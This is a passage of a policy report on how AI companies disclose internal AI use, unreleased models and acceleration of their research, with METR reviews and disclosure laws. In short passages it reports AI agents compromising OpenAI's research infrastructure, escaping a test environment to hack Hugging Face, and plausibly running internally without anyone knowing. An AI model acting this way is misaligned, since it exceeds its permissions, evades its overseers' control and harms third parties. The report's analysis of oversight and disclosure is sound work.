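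The report also includes less flattering details. Over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Agents did very little high-level planning. The most persuasive evidence of change may be an anecdote about the office hours that several teams held for researchers with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

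OpenAI also disclosed its security failures. On 20 July it temporarily shut down part of its training system after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On 7 August, early evidence that the Astra model might have "critical" hacking abilities led the company to restrict work on it to more secure systems. Over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the amount used for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

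Those percentages reveal something that OpenAI didn't state. If A is the computing power that Astra-class models had before the restriction and B is what all the others had, then:

0.172 × B = 0.85 × 0.592 × A, so B ≈ 2.9 × A

Astra-class models therefore accounted for about a quarter of the computing power used in the work OpenAI analysed. This inference is a small example of the problem Google described, in which outsiders combine harmless-looking numbers to learn something new.

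The September report gives no benchmark scores for unreleased models and no overall estimate of how much faster AI has made research. OpenAI says only that the speedup is meaningful and that overall progress probably won't keep pace with measures such as the amount of code. The report also counts managers and infrastructure staff as "researchers", leaves out some use of agents, and relies on an AI system to judge whether tasks succeeded.

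OpenAI's motives seem mixed. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, notes that OpenAI released the report alongside a post in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned of growing dangers and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. OpenAI wants all frontier companies to be required to track this kind of progress publicly. Such a rule would add little work for a company that already collects the data, but the report also alerts voters and regulators to a development they might want to stop.

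The second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), followed on 18 November. OpenAI estimated that in October agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The median researcher was now using $2,400 of AI a day, about four times the August figure, though some of the increase could be due to a switch to more expensive models. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users were spending up to $23,000 a day.

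Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of the complex coding tasks related to inference (running a finished model). The new report also has sections on how researchers divide their time and on an "OpenAI ECI", a counterpart to Anthropic's capability index.

The 46% success rate is more informative than a benchmark score because it comes from work that somebody needed done. But it depends on which tasks researchers give the agents. The rate will rise more slowly than the agents' ability if researchers assign harder work as agents improve, and faster if they have learned to avoid tasks at which agents fail. Readers would need the success rate on a fixed set of tasks to tell which is happening.

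Publishing this kind of data can make AI look less impressive. Naam used it, along with similar data from Google, to argue that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in real work. By Naam's figures, the longest tasks that agents completed 80% of the time would take a person only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Some of the tasks may have been impossible for anyone, as Naam discusses, and 80% is a demanding standard for messy work. Still, anyone who had relied only on benchmark charts would have had to lower their estimate of AI's abilities after reading OpenAI's report.

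### The companies side by side

Naam thinks OpenAI has "set the bar for transparency" on internal use, that Google is starting to follow and that Anthropic has released less. Google's report mainly finds that AI isn't significantly speeding up its research from start to finish, but is automating some components while people remain involved. This sounds very different from Anthropic's warning to investors that it might imminently reach "dramatically accelerated progress". The companies may be in different positions. They may also be using different definitions, since a company can automate many steps of its research and still have to wait for the slowest one.

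Naam criticized Anthropic on 21 November, before Kaplan published the scores of the company's unreleased models, so part of the criticism is out of date. Anthropic's periodic risk reports, such as the one from August 2026, can also cover models the public doesn't have.

The table compares the companies on these points. Its last column gives the grades for information sharing in the two latest editions of the AI Safety Index, a separate assessment by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce the dangers of AI.

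| Company | System card or similar report | Information about unreleased models | Data on its own use of AI | Grade, December 2025 → July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Three weeks late for Deep Research, none for GPT-4.1 | Pretraining loss, accounts of safety failures | Two detailed reports in 2026 | B → B- |
| Anthropic | At launch for Claude 4, before general sale for Mythos Preview | Index scores for three models, risk reports | Staff surveys, amount of code, division of computing power | A- → B+ |
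| Google DeepMind | Three weeks late for Gemini 2.5 Pro, same month for Gemini 4 Argon | None known | Findings and some data in the Argon report | C → B- |
| Meta | Short model card but no technical report for Llama 4 | None known | None known | D- → D+ |
| xAI | Six weeks late for Grok 4 | None known | None known | C → D |
| DeepSeek | Training paper at launch for R1, safety assessment eight months later | None known | Division of computing power for R1 | C- → D- |
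| Alibaba | Technical report about two weeks after Qwen 3 | None known | None known | D+ → D |

OpenAI has said the most about how its staff use AI, and Anthropic has said the most about how good its unreleased models are. Someone who wanted to know how much the most advanced AI has improved would need both kinds of information from both companies.

### The AI Safety Index

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including information sharing. The reviewers include academics such as Sharon Li of the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The grades run from A+ to F and reflect the quality of a company's safety practices as well as its openness.

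The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives Anthropic a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. The Chinese developers Alibaba and Z.ai got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) emphasises the institute's finding that the largest companies had weakened key commitments while their models became more powerful.

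The top three companies got their best grades, from B- to B+, for information sharing. None of them got more than a D+ for existential safety, which concerns plans to prevent AI from causing a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction.

However, six of the eight companies in both editions got a lower grade for information sharing than they had in Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), while Google DeepMind and Meta got a higher one. xAI fell from a C to a D.

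Small changes in grade mean little. OpenAI's overall grade dropped from C+ to C because its score fell from 2.31 to 2.28, just below the cutoff for a C+. A fall as large as xAI's is harder to dismiss, although the judgments of a few experts can vary between editions even when a company's behaviour doesn't.

The two indexes rate some companies differently. The Transparency Index scores DeepSeek one point above Meta, while the AI Safety Index gives Meta the better grade for sharing information. DeepSeek earned many of its points by explaining how it built its model, which matters less to people mainly worried about safety.

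### What explains the differences

A company's rank in the Transparency Index is most strongly associated with its business model. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses (AI21 Labs, Amazon, IBM and Writer) averaged 68 points in 2025. The seven that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two that serve mainly consumers averaged 22.5. Wan and colleagues suggest that businesses ask harder questions than consumers because a business that builds on a model takes on some of its risks.

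All four companies that sell mainly to businesses also wrote their own reports, which raises scores. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the other three companies that wrote their own reports averaged only 36. Having business customers doesn't guarantee a high score either, since Amazon scored 39.

A company's home country explains very little of the difference in disclosure. American companies averaged 43 and the others 35.5, but without IBM the American average drops to 36.5. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which are both Chinese, got the same result on 88 of the 100 indicators. That is weak evidence of a common Chinese approach, because Midjourney and xAI, two American companies that disclosed almost nothing, matched on the same number. In the AI Safety Index, the four highest grades went to American companies and the lowest to Mistral, which is French, but xAI also got an F.

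Regulation should matter eventually, but by 2025 it had had little time to affect disclosure. Companies that had signed the EU's code of practice at least in part scored 11.2 points higher than those that hadn't, though the difference falls to about four points without IBM. The code took effect in August 2025, when the researchers were already scoring companies, and Wan and colleagues (one of whom helped write the code) think it had little influence on the results.

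Since then, changes in companies' grades for information sharing have not closely matched whether they signed the code. Google DeepMind signed and its grade rose, but OpenAI and Anthropic also signed and theirs fell. Meta refused to sign, and its grade rose. The grades are too coarse to rule out an effect, especially since the EU couldn't penalise companies until August 2026, after the latest edition came out.

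Disclosure also depends on how much a company has to lose. IBM, which has been admirably open, reported that its Granite model cost about $10 million to build. That is tiny compared with the cost of a frontier model, and competitors have little reason to copy Granite. Wan and colleagues found that companies were most secretive about computing power for the models that probably used the most of it. Few frontier developers are likely to voluntarily be as open as IBM.

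Companies with similar amounts to lose still differ widely in how much they disclose, and the most plausible explanation is the decisions of their leaders. OpenAI and xAI both sell chatbots to consumers, compete for the same researchers and operate under the same American laws, but only OpenAI has published detailed figures on how its researchers use AI. IBM and Meta were four points apart in 2024 and 64 points apart a year later, although neither had moved to another country or changed its customers. Outsiders can rarely tell who made these decisions or why, so this explanation rests partly on ruling out the others.

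A company's past openness is weak evidence of how much it will disclose about its next model. Among the six companies included in all three editions of the Transparency Index, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to second-to-last.

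## What outside evaluators have seen and been allowed to publish

A company can let outsiders examine its records without publishing everything about its unreleased models. METR has done this at several companies. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, with what it called unprecedented access. It published the results on 5 November.

According to Bot Mutiny, the study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, or a little over six months of one person's work. The team interviewed about fifteen staff and reviewed benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models, and data on computing power, headcount and the use of AI inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what else it saw, which includes measurements from pretraining and reinforcement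 learning and forecasts for a future model.

METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), so it analysed Anthropic's own scores. METR could ask Anthropic's staff how they had run a test but couldn't rerun it.

Anthropic could also refuse individual requests, although Brinsa says METR got more access than it expected. Midway through, the company dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and safer. METR hadn't reached a conclusion yet, so Anthropic didn't suppress a finding, but nobody knows what METR would have found.

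### How much faster, and how much of it is due to AI

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result. METR said it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Some press coverage omitted that the finding applied only to well-specified tasks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. METR says the link between these tasks and broader real-world ability is uncertain.

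The main public evidence is AECI, on which Anthropic's scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it reflects only how precisely METR knows each model's score and ignores the choice of which models to include. METR also tried other assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, which gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these fitted the data about equally well, so METR can't tell from the data which is right. The estimate depends so much on this assumption partly because Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which makes small differences in score hard to interpret.

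METR got a lower figure, 1.4, when it included models from every developer. It suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, making the later rise look steeper than it was, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The first explanation would mean that the 1.9 is too high, while the second would cast more doubt on the comparison with other developers.

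METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but called this judgment substantially uncertain. If the pace doubled from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without AI's extra help would be 1.2. The help AI has added since October 2025 would therefore multiply the pace by about 1.7 (2 ÷ 1.2). The multiplier would be higher relative to having no AI at all, because AI was already helping before then.

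The interviews show why the share is hard to estimate. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speedup. In informal polls on the company's Slack, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, which seems right given its own experiments, in which programmers badly misjudged how much AI sped them up.

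AI wasn't yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life". In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) thinks the central finding is important despite its limits. He also notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

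### Why released models hid the change

Someone who looks only at the models on sale can argue that the pace hardly changed. Mowshowitz, who was always sceptical of this view, describes it as the claim that progress jumped once, when Mythos arrived, and otherwise continued at the old rate. The difference matters a great deal for forecasts, because a single jump puts the technology a few months ahead of schedule, whereas a lasting increase in pace puts it further ahead every month.

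With only a few months of data, a one-time jump in scores looks almost the same as a faster rate of improvement. For example, if scores used to rise by 15.5 points a year, they might jump by 7 points and then continue at the old rate, or start rising steadily by 28.8 points a year.

| Time since the change | One jump of 7 points, then the old pace | Steady rise at the new pace |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 14.8 points | 14.4 points |
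| 8 months | 17.3 points | 19.2 points |
| 12 months | 22.5 points | 28.8 points |

After six months, an observer couldn't tell a lasting change from a single jump. Internal models help because they add recent data points, where the two possibilities start to diverge. METR dated each internal model by when most employees could use it, which put models that Anthropic never sold on the same timeline as those it did. Brinton later used the same dates to estimate the capability gap. The newer internal models made a lasting change look more plausible than a single jump. But at eight months the two possibilities are only about 2 points apart, so a couple of extra months of data can't settle the question.

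According to Mowshowitz, the system card for one of Anthropic's Haiku models had already put the acceleration at about 1.7, and including the recent internal models raised this only to 1.9. Six weeks before METR published, the system card for Opus 5.5 had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times.

These estimates were public, but they don't seem to have convinced many of the people most likely to notice them. Mowshowitz says that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz thinks they should have taken the companies' own statements more seriously. But they had a decent reason not to, since a company that sells AI benefits from saying that AI is speeding up its work. METR's assessment was more persuasive because METR had no such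 financial interest.

Keeping models internal delays this kind of discovery but may not prevent it. If every model reaches the public after the same wait, the public's line eventually has the same slope as the company's, and the acceleration shows up a few months late. If the company neither sells a model nor publishes its score, that model would be permanently missing from the public's line.

### What Anthropic removed

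Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's text before publication. In return, METR could say that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on what was missing. METR says it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions.

Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. The omitted evidence includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much methods have improved, apart from growth in computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some omissions were hard to describe without revealing what METR had agreed to leave out.

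| METR's finding | What a reader can check | What a reader has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| AECI scores are rising 1.9 times as fast | The calculation, using the dates and scores in METR's chart | That Anthropic tested its internal models properly |
| Growth in computing power didn't cause the acceleration | Very little | METR's reading of Anthropic's records |
| AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration | Whether the reasoning makes sense | The figure itself, which is a judgment |
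| No obvious bottleneck stands in the way | Very little | The analysis, which Anthropic redacted |

The first row is the most useful for judging how far ahead the unreleased models are, and the easiest to check. The other rows matter more for judging where AI is heading, but readers have to take them mostly on trust. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

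Seeing the missing evidence might not have settled the matter. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Another evaluator with the same files might reasonably have arrived at 1.5 or 2.5. That uncertainty makes a second opinion especially valuable, which is a good reason to want more people to see the evidence.

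Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, defended the redactions in a post on X, which Brinsa quotes from the Associated Press. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the company's research but "it's hard to say exactly how much". He conceded that the redactions made METR's findings harder to verify, but said that Anthropic had commercial reasons for them and that the missing details could help competitors speed up.

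This defence is strongest for the estimates of algorithmic progress and the details of bottlenecks. A rival that knew which part of the work was slowing Anthropic down could avoid the same problem, and most people who worry about AI progress don't want other laboratories to speed up. Brinsa objects that the public got the conclusion late and without the evidence. He argues that when a model helps to build its successor, oversight has to happen in the months before disclosure. Both points can be correct, since the evidence the public would need to judge the company can also be dangerous to publish.

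### The two versions of the August risk report

On the same day, METR published evidence that what Anthropic told the public differed from what it wrote in private.

In August 2026, Anthropic published its second risk report. It covers February to July 2026 and is 186 pages long, according to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company again rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence than before, because its best tests had become saturated.

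In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, which Brinsa compares with the public one. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it also said it was "plausible" that the overall speedup was already above 2.

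Doubling the pace of progress is one way AI can meet the definition of dramatic acceleration in Anthropic's policy. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's best guess was below 2, so the public wording of "not yet" wasn't false, but it was a poor description because it left out how uncertain the guess was. Suppose the central estimate is 1.97, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 0.3. The chance that the true figure exceeds 2 is then about 46%. Even if the estimate is lowered to 1.8, to allow for Anthropic's suspicion that it was too high, the chance is still about 25%.

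METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, went further after reading her colleagues' assessment and wrote that the models appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Days earlier, Anthropic had told investors that it might reach that threshold imminently but that no existing model had crossed it.

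Some of the disagreement may be about definitions. METR's main estimate compares Anthropic's current pace with its past pace, while the August statement compares the pace with what it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The two comparisons can give different answers even when everyone agrees on the facts. The wording is a problem either way, because Anthropic's own private estimate was less certain than its public one.

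Readers waited almost twelve weeks to learn this, and did so only because METR had seen both versions. Mowshowitz (2026) had noted earlier, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors, could have requested an external review of the August report but hadn't. METR reviewed two sections anyway, the misalignment section on 20 October and the automated research section on 5 November.

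### Earlier reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR had been reading Anthropic's private documents for more than a year by then. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what was withheld from the public. METR had to assume that Anthropic gave many of its answers in good faith, and conceded that its methods wouldn't be reliable if a developer tried to manipulate the review.

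In early 2026, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version and a revision it received on 3 March, and expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the revision. METR said it would publish another review if the public text changed in ways that affected its opinion. This commitment gave outsiders some protection against a company showing its evaluator one document and the public another.

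METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report was the most critical of these. The company argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR agreed with this conclusion but not the argument for it, and said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It thought a staff survey was too small and badly framed to provide much evidence about the risk, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR was reassured mainly by later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

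That review discusses no specific redactions requested by Anthropic, which makes it look more open than the November assessment. But METR notes that the February report relied heavily on evidence Anthropic had never published, such as internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration, and that METR didn't review whether leaving this out was appropriate. A company has little to redact from a report if it summarises its evidence instead of presenting it, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of secrecy.

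In that review, METR also recommended that Anthropic report evidence that would give earlier warning of progress. By August the company had such a leading indicator, but METR had to take the figures behind the 1.97 from the private version.

METR's list of publications includes five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025 and none of any other company's. Anthropic's wording has therefore received more scrutiny than its competitors', and the gap between its public and private versions is known because Anthropic let an evaluator read both. It is unknown whether other companies' private documents differ more from their public ones.

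### The exercise with four companies

Other companies have worked with METR on different terms. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used them and how fast they were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company then decided what non-public information about itself METR could disclose.

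The companies couldn't veto the public report. METR called this a meaningful improvement, because some earlier agreements had required it to submit its reports for approval. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and made minor corrections and additions in response.

The table compares the terms of this exercise with those of the November assessment.

| | Frontier Risk Report (May 2026) | Assessment of Anthropic (November 2026) |
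|---|---|---|
| Could METR use unreleased models? | Yes | No |
| Who controlled the conclusions? | METR | METR |
| What could a company remove? | Any non-public information about itself | Any non-public information |
| When did METR tell readers about a removal? | When it judged the removal highly relevant to its conclusions about risk | Whenever the removal was important to its conclusions |
| How much important evidence was missing? | None beyond what the report notes, in METR's judgment | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

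METR knew more about the models in the spring, because it could test them. But the public can learn more from the November assessment about how far ahead Anthropic's unreleased models are, because Anthropic let METR publish those models' scores. The spring report also addressed a different question, whether AI agents inside the companies could start running on their own without anyone's knowledge. METR concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale.

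The companies kept other kinds of influence over the spring report. Each could withdraw before it approved the information about itself, without readers finding out. METR said it had removed "interesting pieces of color" at companies' request without mentioning each removal. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR explained that its work depends on good relationships with them.

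Letting companies withdraw without public notice weakens unraveling, the economists' term for the pressure to disclose. If METR published a list of every company it had invited, readers could ask why some were missing from the report. Without a list, they can't tell a company that was never invited from one that withdrew because it disliked the results. Nothing suggests that any company did withdraw, but under the rules, readers wouldn't have known if one had. METR probably offered the option because some companies might not have joined otherwise. If so, the public got a weaker report instead of none.

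The ban on comparisons also meant that readers would learn little from the report about which company's internal models are furthest ahead of its public ones, even though METR had tested models from all four companies.

### How independent METR is

The strongest criticism of METR's role came before the November assessment. In September, Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access and compared the arrangement to regulators placing supervisors inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) responded that METR was not a meaningful check because it was too small and too close to Anthropic, which could take away any authority METR had.

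Gyges relied partly on METR's own disclosures that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges wrote that an accountant with ties like these would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

Another tie came to light in November. A member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had the person's work reviewed by a colleague with no such conflict. This was a reasonable response, but the problem is likely to recur because frontier companies want to hire people who can evaluate frontier models.

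Money seems to be a smaller problem. METR says Anthropic didn't pay it for the assessment, though the company supplied free tokens (units of model use), which METR used mostly to analyse data. METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it could afford to work without free tokens.

Losing its access would be harder for METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among its requirements, and says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator that needs a company's private data depends on that company in at least one sense. METR acknowledged in the November assessment that criticising redactions could affect its future access. A reader who commented on the spring report wrote that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than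 the company needs the evaluation."

There is some evidence that METR cares about more than keeping Anthropic happy. It publicly criticised the wording of the August report, said that the company might already have crossed its own threshold, and said that most of the best evidence was missing. But the public can't see what METR chose not to write, and METR has admitted to some restraint in the past.

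Gyges's point about size is harder to answer, because two and a half people had eleven weeks to understand the research of one of the largest AI companies. Anthropic partly addressed this in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now have company equipment, workspace in its offices and access to internal tools. Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions. More people and better tools will help METR understand what is happening inside the company, but won't by themselves allow it to share what it learns.

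Even inside METR, few people have that knowledge. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and limits the most sensitive details about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who use codenames when they discuss them. This protects the companies from leaks, and without it they would probably share less. It also means that the only people at an outside evaluator who know about an unreleased model may be a handful of researchers who can't discuss it with their colleagues.

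### Parliament's request for the missing evidence

On 27 November the House of Commons committee that covers business and science wrote to Anthropic about METR's assessment and asked it to explain the basis for the redactions.

In a reply dated 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, called METR's findings serious and said the company broadly agreed with them. White repeated that the omitted information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, and said Anthropic couldn't give the committee that information or the unredacted report. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

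Anthropic's stated reason is weaker here than it was for the public version. A parliamentary committee doesn't build AI models, and Commons committees can take written evidence in confidence. The evidence could still leak, and a company might worry about setting a precedent for other legislatures. But METR's staff had already seen the evidence under an agreement to protect it, and White didn't explain why the committee couldn't have had a similar arrangement.

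## Laws and proposals that would require disclosure

The Commons committee wrote to Anthropic asking for the missing evidence, and the company declined. Companies have less room to refuse when a law requires disclosure. California and the European Union already require frontier developers to report on their models, and New York will from January 2027. But legislators designed these laws to prevent catastrophes, not to keep the public up to date, and most of the information they require about unreleased models goes to officials in confidence.

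### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts extra duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that officials don't yet know which safety rules work, so the state lets companies write their own, requires them to publish and follow those rules, and hopes to learn enough to write better laws later.

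Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) lists four duties:

- Large developers must publish a safety framework, which explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use.
- Every frontier developer must publish a report by the time it offers a new model to third parties. Large developers have to include summaries of their risk assessments and say whether outsiders took part. A system card can serve as this report.
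- Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.
- Developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The quarterly summary is the only regular report on unreleased models, and companies submit it confidentially under the California Legislature's *SB 53*. SB 53 exempts both the summary and incident reports from the state's public records law. From January 2027 the office will publish a yearly account that combines the incidents and leaves out names. A company could therefore obey the law without the public knowing that its best model exists. The law also doesn't require the quarterly summary to include any test scores, so even the state may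 not learn how capable the model is.

Companies may redact their public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to the law firm ZwillGen. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The law also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. Anthropic's August statement that AI had not "yet" doubled its research pace would probably not violate this rule, because it matched the company's best guess and was about the speed of research, not catastrophic risk.

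The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek it. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act closely follows SB 53. Charnock and colleagues note that it also requires safety frameworks to cover internal use and requires developers to send the state confidential quarterly summaries. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and the state can seek up to $1 million in penalties for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the law and publish annual reports. Illinois has passed a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

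The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way for a company to show that it meets binding duties in the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter is for developers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Signatories give the European Commission's AI Office their safety framework, and a report on each model by the time they put it on the EU market. The report must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop or evaluate other models. Signatories also report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

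These duties mostly don't apply to a model that never goes on sale. However, the Act also requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold for systemic risk, which can be before the model goes on sale, and the Commission must publish a list of such models. The list could at least reveal that a model exists, but it is unclear whether the notification duty applies to a model that its developer intends to use only for its own research.

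Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), another law firm, contrasts SB 53, which makes companies publish their release reports, with the EU's rules, under which similar information goes to regulators. The code asks signatories to publish summaries only where needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can leave out sensitive commercial details. The EU's penalties are much heavier, though. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that break the Act up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its latest quarterly level for a year, 3% would be about $2 billion.

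### The federal framework

The June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give American officials access to the best models up to 30 days before release. This arrangement is the hardest to describe because the administration has declined to release details of how it works. Outsiders don't know what companies hand over, what officials test, or what happens when a model fails. The framework would seem not to cover a model that a company never plans to release. Companies also learned from that month's export controls that officials have other ways to stop a release.

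In September, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI were among the companies that signed a separate voluntary accord at the White House. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) says the accord includes internal and external audits and scrutiny by company boards, and that the administration was considering whether to make it binding. The public would see only the findings that the auditors and boards chose to publish.

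| Rule | What the public gets | What only officials get | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force | Safety framework, report at release, yearly anonymous account of incidents from 2027 | Quarterly summaries on internal use, incident reports | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety framework, report at release, yearly report by the state | Quarterly summaries on internal use, incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million |
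| EU code and AI Act, in force | Summaries of the framework and model reports where necessary, list of models with systemic risk | Full framework and model reports, incident reports | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Federal framework, voluntary | Nothing so far | Access to models before release | None known |

### Whether companies comply

Outsiders can check only the disclosures that SB 53 makes public, and they have already found a possible breach. Forlini and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, has accused OpenAI of violating the law. In a framework published in May, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk and assign it a tier from one to three for each kind. The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra mention no tiers.

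OpenAI said it was confident that it complied. It had tested the models under its Preparedness Framework, an older set of rules, and said that the newer document is an explanation of how its practices fit legal requirements. That answer is reasonable for hacking and weapons, which the older rules cover, but poor for loss of control, the danger that a model escapes its developer's authority, because the older rules have no such category. If the Midas Project is right about all three models, OpenAI could owe $3 million.

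The case also shows a weakness in the law, because a company that must do whatever it promises can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

A more serious case came in July, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state said the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. Under the law, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, thinks the governor should have signed his broader bill in 2024 instead of vetoing it.

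OpenAI seems to agree that the law is too weak. It had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). The attorney general opened an investigation and served a subpoena on the company on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that he sued in November, blaming the hack on a lack of safeguards. The public may learn more from the lawsuit than it would have from an incident report, because court records are usually open and SB 53's incident reports are not.

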